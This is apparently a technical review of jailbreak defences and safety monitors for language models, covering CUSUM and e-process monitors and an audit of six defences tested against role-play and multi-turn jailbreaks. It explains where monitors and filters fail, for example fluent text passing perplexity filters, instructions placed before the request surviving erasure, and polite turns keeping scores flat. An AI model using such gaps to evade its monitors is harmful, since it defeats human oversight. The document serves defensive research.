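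The benchmark has no row for Llama Guard without deletions, so its results cannot separate the protection gained by erasing tokens from that gained by checking the whole prompt. It also reused attack prompts found against the undefended models. An attacker who searched against the wrapper itself could have achieved higher success rates, especially where the premise fails and only the filter and the model's own refusals remain.

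## Sequential monitors and the bounds they offer

Smoothing, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check evaluate one prompt at a time. A multi-turn attack spreads a harmful aim over several messages, none of which has to look harmful alone. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites published attacks of this kind with success rates above 90% against strong models. A sequential monitor scores every turn, combines the scores into a running statistic and halts the conversation when the statistic crosses a threshold.

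Sequential monitors can have two kinds of guarantee. A delay guarantee limits the time between the start of an attack and the alarm. A false-alarm guarantee limits how often the monitor interrupts harmless conversations, but implies nothing about attacks.

### The CUSUM rule and Lorden's result

The best-known rule with a delay guarantee is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control. It starts at G₀ = 0 and updates after every turn:

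G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + l_i).

The monitor raises an alarm when G_i reaches a threshold h. The increment l_i is the evidence from turn i. If x_i is the turn's score, f₀ the density of scores in harmless conversation and f₁ their density during an attack, then l_i = ln(f₁(x_i)/f₀(x_i)), which is positive when the score is more typical of an attack than of harmless conversation. Because G never falls below zero, a long harmless opening cannot build up a negative total that would delay the alarm during a later attack.

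Gary Lorden gave the rule its theory in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, calls this the first optimality result for the worst-case version of the problem. Lorden considered all rules that run for at least γ harmless turns, on average, before a false alarm. Among these he looked for the smallest average delay in the worst case, meaning the least convenient starting time for the attack and the least convenient harmless scores before it. CUSUM with h = ln γ meets the false-alarm condition, and its delay is approximately

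ln γ / D,

where D is the average of l_i during an attack. As γ grows, no rule can do better to a first approximation. The formula has a simple reading, since the monitor has to collect ln γ units of evidence and each attacking turn supplies D of them on average. According to Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, later work proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ.

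The classical theorem assumes independent scores, known densities f₀ and f₁, and a single change that lasts. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes how Tze Leung Lai extended the result in 1998 to dependent scores under further conditions. All versions need the drift premise:

*the average of l_i is negative in harmless conversation and positive during an attack.*

If l_i is the true log-likelihood ratio and the two densities differ, the drift premise holds automatically. A monitor for a language model seldom has the true densities and uses a learned score instead, so somebody has to check that the drift has the right sign both before and after the change. Pratap and colleagues, who measured a CUSUM monitor's alarm rate on jailbreaks, advise operators to read the drift premise before trusting any claim of optimality.

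### A worked example

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0 in harmless conversation and 1 during an attack. The log-likelihood ratio is then l_i = x_i − 0.5, so the drift is −0.5 before the attack and +0.5 after it starts. Scores of 0.2, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.3 would take G to 0, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.3.

To average at least 1,000 harmless turns per false alarm, the monitor needs a threshold of h = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. The expected delay before it detects an attack is then 6.9/0.5, or about 14 turns. Although every premise holds, the monitor catches only about 18% of eight-turn attacks before they end.

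In the next table, this rule stays fixed while the attack's mean score falls. The delays are calculated with G at zero when the attack starts, using a standard approximation that allows for the statistic jumping past the threshold. The last column shows the delay of a rule that is redesigned for the lower mean but keeps the same threshold.

| Mean score in the attack | Drift of the fixed rule | Average turns to alarm | 8-turn attacks caught | Average turns, redesigned rule |
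|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 14 | 18% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 65 | 1% | 52 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 260 | 0.2% | 140 |
| 0 (no attack) | −0.5 | 6,400 | 0.01% | – |

At a mean of 0.5, the statistic has no tendency to rise. At 0.3 it tends to fall, and only an unusual run of high scores can trigger an alarm. False alarms in harmless conversation arise the same way, so alarms at 0.3 are mostly due to chance, though they are more frequent than with no attack. In both rows the drift premise is false for the fixed rule, so Lorden's result no longer describes its delay.

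Redesigning the rule makes the premise true again, but the delays remain long. An attacking turn with a mean score of 0.3 supplies only 0.045 units of evidence on average, however the scores are added up, so even an optimal rule can be too slow to be useful.

An operator can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. With h = 4, the rule designed for a mean of 1 has an average delay of about eight turns, but Lorden's condition guarantees an average of only 55 harmless turns per false alarm. The actual average would be about 340, compared with 6,400 at the higher threshold.

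Xie and colleagues show the same trade-off in a simulation where the mean moves from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations. In their single run, a threshold of 2 raised an alarm 60 observations after the change, while a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay was lucky, because by the approximation used above, a threshold of 2 takes about 250 observations on average when the statistic starts from zero.

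The theory measures detection delay, which assumes that a late alarm is still useful. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that delay may be the wrong criterion when a change has limited length and an alarm after its end counts as a miss. If an attacker can finish a conversation in eight turns, the probability of an alarm within eight turns is more useful than the delay, and Lorden's result does not give this probability.

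### SafeDream and short conversations

*SafeDream* applies CUSUM to whole conversations. Before each reply, a small trained network converts the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, into a risk score between 0 and 1. The increment l_i is the log-odds of this score minus a baseline κ. The model refuses to answer once G reaches the threshold. When G is somewhat below it, a second component simulates eight attacking and eight harmless three-turn continuations. If G would climb much higher in the attacking ones, the monitor raises the alarm early.

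Yan and colleagues measured the *lead*, the number of turns by which the alarm precedes the first harmful answer. They tested on three collections of multi-turn attacks.

| Benchmark | Average lead (turns) | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 | 6.6% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 | 8.0% |

The best of the eight comparison defences had leads between 0.31 and 0.55 turns. The five that were separate safety filters had negative leads, so on average they reacted after the harmful answer.

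These results are useful, but they are measurements rather than guarantees. Yan and colleagues introduce CUSUM as provably optimal for a given false-alarm rate, but the proof assumes that the increments are true log-likelihood ratios. A learned score may not meet that condition, and the simulated continuations add alarms that are not part of the CUSUM rule. The false-alarm rates also depend on the harmless conversations in the test, which GPT-4o wrote on the same topics as the attacks. Ordinary traffic could give higher or lower rates.

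The paper's baseline violates the drift premise. The paper defines κ as the average log-odds in harmless conversations, and subtracting this average makes the harmless drift exactly zero, whereas the premise requires it to be negative. In the worked example, a statistic with zero drift took 65 turns on average to reach the threshold, and one with a drift of −0.5 took 6,400. XGuard-Train conversations have only about five turns, so the difference would hardly show in the tests. In long harmless conversations, however, a monitor built exactly as described would raise far more alarms than Lorden's formula implies.

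Yan and colleagues also removed one component at a time and repeated the test on XGuard-Train.

| Version | Attacks caught | Average lead (turns) | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 88.7% | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 1.49 | 13.8% |
| Without simulated continuations | 75.4% | 0.53 | 10.2% |

The version without CUSUM caught more attacks and caught them earlier, but it interrupted nearly twice as many harmless conversations. Accumulating evidence therefore had the drawback that the theory predicts. In the last row, removing the simulations raised the false-alarm rate, which is harder to explain. Under the paper's decision rule, simulations can only add alarms, so removing them should not raise the rate if nothing else changes. The thresholds or the trained score probably changed too, so the row does not isolate the effect of the simulations.

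### Detecting the start of a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the same theory within a single answer. The monitor reads the answer token by token and should react when the model starts making claims that its source documents do not support. Itkin replaces the log-likelihood ratio with a learned score and states the drift premise as a condition for the delay formula.

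The test used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the unsupported passages, and 943 of the answers contained at least one. Itkin estimates that the 33 measurements available for each token carry about 3.5 units of evidence. With one false alarm allowed per 100 correct tokens on average, Lorden's limit is (ln 100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens, but real detectors were much slower.

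| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, each token judged alone | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, each token judged alone | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The recurrent network, a model that carries information from one token to the next, was the fastest detector in the table but caught the fewest onsets. The average delay doesn't reflect the misses because it includes only the onsets a detector caught. When Itkin counted each miss as the largest delay possible in that answer, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. According to the abstract, every detector caught under a third of onsets, but the paper's results include the 40% above. The limit on false alarms was also high. Answers averaged about 120 tokens, so the monitor could raise roughly one false alarm in every correct answer.

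Most of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens comes from the score. Itkin calculates that the score delivers only 0.78 of the 3.5 units per token, for which the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. The rest of the gap arises because the formula assumes independent increments, while consecutive scores had a correlation of 0.94. Rescaling the score made no difference because it multiplies the threshold and the drift by the same factor.

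The theorem's assumption that the change lasts is also doubtful here. In Itkin's model, unsupported passages average 11 tokens, and only about a third run longer than that. An alarm after 11.5 tokens therefore often comes after the passage has ended.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

CUSUM's false-alarm condition concerns the average time between false alarms. If the monitor runs indefinitely, it will eventually raise a false alarm. An *e-process* can provide a stronger guarantee by limiting the probability that a false alarm ever occurs.

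An e-process is a running statistic M_t defined relative to a null hypothesis, usually that the conversation is harmless. It is never negative, and its average under the null hypothesis is at most 1, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop monitoring. For example, if a gambler starts with one coin, plays a fair game and cannot borrow, the gambler's money has this property. Some gamblers get rich, but no rule for when to stop playing raises the average above one coin.

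Ville's inequality limits how many can get rich:

*Pr[M_t ever reaches 1/α] ≤ α, if the null hypothesis is true.*

Suppose the monitor stops as soon as M reaches 20. The average value of M when the monitor stops is at least 20 times the probability that M reaches 20. Since the average cannot exceed 1, that probability is at most 1/20. A threshold of 20 thus gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole conversation, however long it lasts. By comparison, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

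The usual way to build an e-process is to multiply likelihood ratios. Suppose a safety filter gives each turn a high or a low safety score. Low scores occur in 20% of harmless turns and 50% of attacking turns, independently from turn to turn. A low score multiplies M by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a high score multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The average factor under harmless traffic is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, as the definition requires. If M starts at 1, four low scores in a row raise it to 39 and trigger the alarm.

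The logarithm of this statistic is CUSUM's sum without the reset at zero, so harmless turns before an attack delay its detection. In the earlier example with bell-curve scores, 20 harmless turns would bring the logarithm to about −10. An attack would then have to raise it by about 13 to reach ln 20, which takes 26 turns on average. The product suits distinguishing conversations that are harmless throughout from those that are attacks throughout. CUSUM works better when an attack starts partway through, but it lacks the lifetime limit.

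Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee detection. A monitor whose statistic always equals 1 satisfies the inequality and never raises an alarm. Detection depends on the scores that a real attack produces. If low scores made up 30% of the turns in the example, the logarithm of M would fall on average, because the multipliers were chosen for attacks in which low scores make up 50%. The monitor would miss most such attacks, even though the false-alarm guarantee would still hold.

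### E-valuator and the choice of null

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to supervise AI agents, which carry out a task through a sequence of actions. A separate model, the verifier, scores each action. The null hypothesis is that the agent will reach a correct result, so a false alarm means halting work that would have succeeded. The test statistic is the probability of the scores so far if the agent will fail, divided by their probability if it will succeed.

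Nobody knows these two probabilities exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a small classifier for each step to estimate their ratio. Such an estimate need not be an e-process, and the threshold 1/α then has no proof behind it. They therefore offer a second threshold that does not depend on the estimate being right:

1. Collect successful runs that the classifiers were not trained on.
2. Record the highest value that the statistic reached in each run.
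3. Set the threshold at one of the highest of these values, chosen so that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α with probability at most δ.

With α = δ = 0.05, the method needs at least 59 successful runs, and with exactly 59 the threshold is the highest value that any of them reached. With fewer runs, the method sets an infinite threshold, so the monitor never halts anything. This satisfies the guarantee but makes the monitor useless. The overall false-alarm rate is at most α + δ, or 10%. The premise is that successful runs, both in calibration and in later use, are independent draws from the same distribution.

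Halting runs that look likely to fail saves computation. On one of six datasets, the method kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions against a much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold. The null class was again the good one, meaning correct solutions in the mathematics tests and harmless output in the safety tests. On mathematics problems answered by the open model Mistral-7B, the version with threshold 1/α exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate, whether that was set at 5% or 10%, while the version with the calibrated threshold stayed within its limit. Mistral-7B solved only 26% of the problems, so a shortage of correct solutions may have made the estimated ratios unreliable.

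Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitors for safety on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, and on a second collection of single exchanges. All monitors kept false alarms within their limits on both. They caught fewer than 80% of the harmful cases in the conversations, which were scored by the general-purpose filter Llama Guard, and nearly all of those in the single exchanges, which were scored by a filter trained for that collection. E-valuator's calibrated version caught the most in the conversations, while the simple monitors caught the most in the single exchanges and raised their alarms earlier on both. Detection depended more on the quality of the scores than on the statistical method applied to them.

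The simple monitor can also be calibrated to limit missed attacks instead of false alarms, though this causes more interruptions. Schirmer and colleagues say E-valuator cannot do this, but Sadhuka and colleagues note that an operator could swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures. The test would then collect evidence that a run is good, and the operator would have to distrust every run that had not yet passed.

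A monitor's null hypothesis can be something other than good behaviour. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) monitor a stream of attack prompts to detect new kinds of attack. Their null hypothesis is that the prompts come from a *known* kind of attack, so a false alarm means mistaking a familiar attack for a new one. Their bound does not limit how often harmless prompts would trigger the monitor. It also applies only to a decision at one fixed time, not to the full duration of the stream.

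### When harmless traffic raises the statistic

Ville's inequality needs the average of M to stay at or below 1 in harmless conversation. Suppose that the traffic has changed since calibration and harmless turns now raise M by 5% each on average. After t steps its average can be 1.05^t. Dividing M by this growth restores the premise, and the inequality then gives

*Pr[false alarm within t steps] ≤ 1.05^t / 20.*

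| Steps (t) | Bound on the false-alarm probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 40 | 35% |
| 60 | 93% |
| 62 or more | above 100%, no information |

In the example with high and low scores, average growth is 5% when the share of harmless turns with low scores rises from 20% to 22.7%. No operator would notice such a small change in a few conversations.

The monitor does not necessarily fail when its bound does, at 62 steps. In this example, a few conversations with very large values of M raise the average, while M still falls in a typical conversation. An operator who knew the new share of low scores could calculate a different bound. M raised to the power 0.78 does not grow on average under the changed traffic, so Ville's inequality limits the lifetime false-alarm rate to 20^(−0.78), or just under 10%. The original 5% guarantee is lost, but the true rate may be only moderately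 worse. However, the operator lacked the information about current traffic that this calculation requires.

In the same example, the average logarithm of the multiplier is still clearly negative at 22.7%, so the harmless half of CUSUM's drift premise holds even though M is no longer an e-process. An average multiplier of at most 1 implies an average logarithm of at most zero, but the reverse is not true. A monitor can therefore pass a check of its drift even though its lifetime false-alarm bound no longer holds.

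### Two monitors that state their premises

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) considers a compromised server that leaks a model's parameters through the text it produces. The detector repeats each request on a trusted server and compares the results. Small numerical differences between machines also cause mismatches, so the detector first has to estimate how often mismatches occur when the server is not compromised. It then collects evidence that they are occurring more often than that.

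The calibration uses 125 responses known to be honest, and another 125 define the kinds of mismatch to count. The guarantee allows at most a 0.5% chance of an unlucky calibration and, with an alarm threshold of 1/0.005 = 200, at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm after a good calibration. The total probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%. The guarantee requires the same prompt distribution, model, hardware and software as during calibration. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues state this and warn that a change in any of them may require a new calibration.

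The detector leaves some room for error by using a high estimate of what the true mismatch rate could be, rather than the rate it observed. For a kind of mismatch that never occurred in the 125 responses, this estimate is still 5.6%, so honest traffic could change enough to produce such mismatches in 5% of responses without breaking the guarantee. However, a real leak has to produce them in more than 5.6% of responses before evidence accumulates.

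None of the honest streams in their tests caused an alarm. The researchers resampled these streams from a fixed set of honest responses, which guaranteed the premise of unchanged traffic. The result confirms that the detector works under its premise, but does not show what happens when users start asking different questions. The detector caught one type of leak every time on all four models, but in several settings of another type it caught the leak only some of the time or never, and the theorem guarantees neither outcome.

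In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) study a model that keeps changing because its operator is still training it. Their running example is a hospital that permits at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. The system releases an answer only if the model's confidence passes a threshold, and it runs one e-process for each of 15 candidate thresholds. Here the null hypothesis is that a threshold is *unsafe*. When a threshold's e-process grows large enough, the system certifies that threshold and may use it. If it has certified none, it withholds the answer.

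A monitor such as E-valuator lets a run continue until it has strong evidence of failure, whereas Khosravi and Huo's system releases nothing until it has strong evidence of safety. Its standard of proof is also higher. Because the system tests 15 thresholds and may restart its tests later, the statistic has to reach about 490 in the first round when the permitted error δ is 5%. A single test at that level would need only 20.

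Their theorem limits the share of released answers that fail the check, at all times simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The limit is the permitted rate plus an allowance for drift, plus terms that shrink as the number of released answers grows. It rests on several conditions:

- Each training update uses only information from earlier rounds.
- Answers with lower confidence are at least as likely to fail the check as those with higher confidence.
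- The boundary between safe and unsafe thresholds stays sufficiently stable between restarts.
- The actual drift in risk stays within the allowance.

The paper's abstract mentions the first two but omits the two about stability over time, which matter most for a model in continual training. If the hospital allows for two percentage points of drift, its limit rises from 5% to 7% before the remaining terms are added, and if the real drift is larger, the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem as stated also leaves the constants in the shrinking terms unspecified, so the hospital cannot use it to calculate the limit after its first 100 answers, for example.

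In experiments on 480 streams from eight specialist tests, Khosravi and Huo's method was the only one of ten that stayed within the risk limit and continued to release answers in every setting. Both their theorem and their experiments count only failures of the automatic check, and they tell operators to use other safeguards for harms that the check does not cover.

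## An audit of six defences outside their premises

Most test results so far came from the people who designed the defence being tested. Pratap and colleagues tested six defences that others had designed, using attacks chosen to fall outside the defences' premises, and compared the results with those of undefended models.

The researchers used six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The models ran on a local workstation, where no provider screens the traffic and a wrapper may be the only safeguard besides the model's own training. The attacks were 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, Discord and earlier papers, plus some that the researchers wrote. The prompts included role-plays with invented personas, hypothetical scenarios, reworded requests, altered opening instructions and harmful tasks split over several turns. The single-turn prompts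 averaged about 400 tokens. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels.

Three of the defences have formal guarantees: SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and a sequential monitor. The other three rest on measured results.

### Perplexity filtering, semantic smoothing and self-denoised smoothing

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of n tokens,

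perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_t),

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the text was as hard to predict as a series of random choices among 1,000 equally likely tokens.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that nearly 90% of about 1,400 GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2, a small older model. Some harmless prompts scored even higher, especially short phrases, code and formulas. They therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in their test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

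Long prompts can hide a strange suffix, because the logarithm of perplexity is an average over all tokens. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a blog post that reproduced these measurements, models a typical GCG prompt as a request of about 15 tokens with a perplexity of 10, followed by a 28-token suffix with a perplexity of 25,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 1,700. If the same suffix followed 200 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 30, the prompt's perplexity would be only about 70.

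A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of a prompt separately. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), attacks optimised for low perplexity almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. About one in ten ordinary prompts also triggered a filter.

Semantic smoothing keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the character changes with rewrites that should preserve the meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses seven kinds of rewrite, including spelling correction, translation, paraphrase and summary. A small trained network selects the rewrites. It tends to select lighter edits for harmless prompts and summaries for attacks, since a summary can remove the fictional frame around a request.

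Self-denoised smoothing hides random words and asks the model to fill the gaps before answering, then takes a vote. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a certificate that covers word replacement in classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For jailbreaks, the paper reports only measurements. With 30% of words hidden, Vicuna refused 68% of PAIR attacks aimed at the defended model, compared with 28% without the defence.

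Semantic smoothing also reduced PAIR's success on Vicuna from 76% to 34% when the attack targeted the defended model. Pratap and colleagues group PAIR with the token-level attacks, but its prompts are fluent, and the SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing papers both class it as an attack on meaning. Earlier tests had therefore shown some protection against fluent attacks, and the audit adds newer models and longer prompts from public sources.

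### From a premise to a prediction

For each defence, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the premise, asked whether a semantic attack could satisfy it, and worked out what pattern the data should show if the premise failed. They say they settled these predictions before looking at the results.

| Defence | Premise | Predicted pattern if the premise fails |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks the attack | ASR at or above the undefended rate |
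| Erase-and-check | The attack is a suffix that one can delete | Same ASR at every depth, with each prompt's shortened versions all safe or all unsafe |
| Sequential monitor | Scores rise on average once an attack begins | Few or late alarms, no more common than false alarms |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are improbable text | Almost no detections at any threshold |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewriting breaks the attack but keeps the meaning | ASR at or above the undefended rate, with lopsided votes |
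| Self-denoised smoothing | Filling the gaps removes the attack | Results follow the model's own behaviour, with added noise |

This method makes vague explanations testable. But each prediction also needs an assumption about what the wrapper does to a semantic attack, for example that a rewrite will preserve the harmful intent. If a prediction fails, that assumption may be wrong even though the premise was false.

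### Results for single prompts

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each model. SmoothLLM used swaps with q = 10% and ten copies. Semantic smoothing and self-denoised smoothing used seven copies each.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised | Semantic | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
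| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% | 11.5% |

No defence reliably protected both vulnerable models, Phi-4 and Granite. Pratap and colleagues stress that 11 of the 30 defended results are worse than the undefended rate. That count is skewed, because the other four models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so their 20 results could only stay at zero or rise. Among the ten results for Phi-4 and Granite, four rose and six fell.

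Only 80 of the 600 combinations of prompt and model produced a jailbreak without a defence, which also limits what the audit can establish about premises. SmoothLLM's premise, for example, is about prompts that jailbreak the undefended model, so the other 520 combinations cannot test it.

### A filter that never fired

The perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 records, which covered the 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds. All 346 successful jailbreaks passed through it.

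This is the audit's best-supported result. Alon and Kamfonas had reported the same weakness, and the blog post found that human-written jailbreaks mostly had perplexities between 20 and 60, similar to ordinary text. In Google's tests of attacks hidden in emails, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter also worked very well against unreadable attacks and poorly against readable ones.

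Pratap and colleagues go further and claim that no threshold could restore detection without blocking most harmless traffic. Their data do not establish this, because they ran no harmless prompts through the filter. They also used ratios from 2 to 10 as thresholds, applied to windows of ten tokens, whereas Alon and Kamfonas used a cut-off near 1,000 for the whole prompt. The claim depends on the other studies, which compared attacks with ordinary text.

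The silent filter is also an accidental control for the rest of the audit. A filter that never fires doesn't change the model's answers, so the last column of the table should match the undefended rates. Instead, Phi-4's ASR fell from 24% to 11% and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5%. If each rate came from 100 independent answers, a gap as large as Phi-4's would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The paper mentions another 803 records that a token-ratio rule "filtered" without raising an alarm. If the rule blocked those prompts, that might explain why Phi-4's rate fell, but not why Gemma's rose.

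Differences of this size may therefore come from how the researchers ran or judged the tests. A single comparison with the undefended rate is not enough to attribute a 13-point change to one of the other defences.

### Character changes and Phi-4

The attack success rate against Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues present this increase as harm caused by the defence (p ≈ 0.03). They suggest that random characters leave the meaning of a role-play intact but make the text less like the requests that Phi-4 learned to refuse. A model with weaker safety training would then comply more often.

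The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The rise is only one point larger than the change under the filter that never fired, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. If no defence had any effect, ten independent comparisons on the two vulnerable models would still produce at least one result this extreme more than a quarter of the time.

SmoothLLM's vote could account for part of the rise even if the character changes had no effect. By the binomial formula, a majority vote over ten copies can raise the success rate for a set of prompts to at most 1.23 times the rate for single answers, which would take Phi-4 from 24% to 29.5%. The remaining eight or nine points would have to come from the character changes or chance.

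Pratap and colleagues predict that more character changes would widen the gap for models like Phi-4, but they tested only q = 10%. Repeating the test at several values of q, with several undefended runs for comparison, would show whether the harm is real. For Granite, SmoothLLM lowered the ASR from 56% to 49%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The paper describes the failure as α, the chance that one altered copy of a prompt fails to jailbreak the model, going to zero. That cannot be right for the four models that refused nearly everything, because almost every copy fails and α is close to one. The results fit the simpler description that the character changes had little effect on how often most models refused. The paper does not estimate α directly, although the ten votes for each prompt would allow it.

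### Rewriting a prompt and filling its gaps

Under semantic smoothing, Phi-4's ASR rose to 32% and Granite's to 62.5%. The predicted reason is that a rewrite that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves an attack that works through meaning. Both rises could be due to chance, even treating the 200 runs per model as independent, although they used only 100 prompts. But even no effect would be disappointing for a defence designed to stop fluent attacks.

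The audit's results may also understate what the defence can do. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, choosing rewrites at random reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 58%, while choosing them with a trained network reduced it to 34%. The audit's stated settings mention seven rewritten copies but no trained network. The prompts also differ, and a 400-token role-play with several characters may survive being summarised better than a short PAIR prompt.

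Self-denoised smoothing had a much clearer effect on Granite, halving its ASR from 56% to 28%. This 28-point fall is twice as large as SmoothLLM's 14-point rise on Phi-4, even though Pratap and colleagues call that rise the largest single-turn effect in the study. With p ≈ 0.00006, the fall remains significant after correction for all 30 comparisons. On Phi-4, self-denoised smoothing raised ASR from 24% to 36% (p ≈ 0.06).

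The reported rates leave out 43 of the 600 self-denoised runs, which ended in errors. The paper gives only the total number of errors, not the number for each model. If the errors were spread evenly, Granite lost about seven runs, too few to explain the fall. If nearly all of them were Granite's, the missing runs could include most of its jailbreaks.

The researchers describe this defence as a reconstruction machine, because the most natural way to fill the gaps in a role-play is to restore it. That explanation may fit Phi-4, but Granite's result suggests that the defence sometimes removed something the attack depended on. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but still conclude that the defence adds noise rather than protection.

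### The same result at every depth

Pratap and colleagues tested erase-and-check by deleting up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt from the end, or about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average. The attack success rate was 13.16% at all three depths. In all 1,800 records, the shortened versions of a prompt were either all safe or all unsafe, as predicted.

The three depths may match exactly because they share one set of answers. New answers from the models would probably have varied a little from depth to depth. If the answers are shared, the three depths amount to one measurement of the ASR rather than three.

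The paper concludes that no contiguous part of these prompts carries the attack. The test supports this only for text at the end of a prompt, because suffix mode deletes from the end. If an attacker puts extra instructions before the request, every shortened version still contains them, and the deletions may remove the request instead. The audit's own attacks included altered opening instructions. Insertion mode would have tested the broader claim.

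The paper also wrongly describes erase-and-check in one passage as a majority vote. Other passages give the actual rule, which blocks a prompt if even one version is flagged. The rule matters for the 283 records in which every version was "unsafe", 91 of which the paper counts as successful jailbreaks that the defence missed. The paper's wording allows two readings of "unsafe". If it was the filter's label, the procedure of Kumar and colleagues would have blocked all 283, leaving 146 of the roughly 237 jailbreaks and lowering the ASR from 13.2% to 8.1%. If it described the model's answers to the shortened prompts, these records do not show what the filter did.

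The paper also reports that the certificate's "soundness" held, with no false positives in 93.84% of conversations. But all the prompts were jailbreak attempts, so the test could not measure false alarms on harmless prompts.

### The monitor and the split-up requests

For the multi-turn test, Pratap and colleagues spread harmful tasks over four turns and ran 1,000 conversations per model with a published monitor active. The monitor reads the whole conversation after each turn and decides whether to halt it. Its designers did not specify how to accumulate evidence, so the auditors added a CUSUM rule.

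| Model | Single-turn ASR, no defence | Multi-turn ASR, with monitor | Conversations with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 75.7% | 12.7% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |

Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor raised no alarm in 2,220 of those (87.9%). Refusing single prompts did not protect DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen from the same kind of request split into pieces.

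The comparison with false alarms is much weaker. The monitor raised 523 alarms in the 3,474 conversations where no jailbreak succeeded, a rate of 15.1%, compared with 12.1% in those where one did. The first group, which the paper calls "clean", consisted of attacks that the model had resisted, so an alarm in one of them was correct. The audit did not measure how often the monitor interrupts harmless conversations.

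Some of those 523 alarms may have prevented a jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues ran no multi-turn attacks without the monitor, so we can't tell how many of the halted conversations would have succeeded. If all of them would have, the ASR would have been 50.8% without the monitor, compared with 42.1% with it. If none would have, the monitor made no difference. The +28.8-point change listed for the monitor in the paper's table compares four-turn attacks with single prompts, so it doesn't measure the monitor's effect.

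Based on the per-model figures, about 362 alarms would have come in successful jailbreaks if alarms had been unrelated to success within each model, but only 306 did. Halted attacks would produce this pattern, and so would blatant attacks that both set off the monitor and make the model refuse.

Pratap and colleagues attribute the silence to a failure of the drift premise: when every turn looks polite, the scores do not rise and CUSUM has nothing to add up. This is likely, but alarm counts cannot prove it, because a rule with a high threshold can stay silent for four turns even when the premise is true. In the earlier example, with a drift of +0.5 and a threshold of 6.9, CUSUM would catch only about 1% of attacks within four turns. Average increments and the threshold would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports neither.

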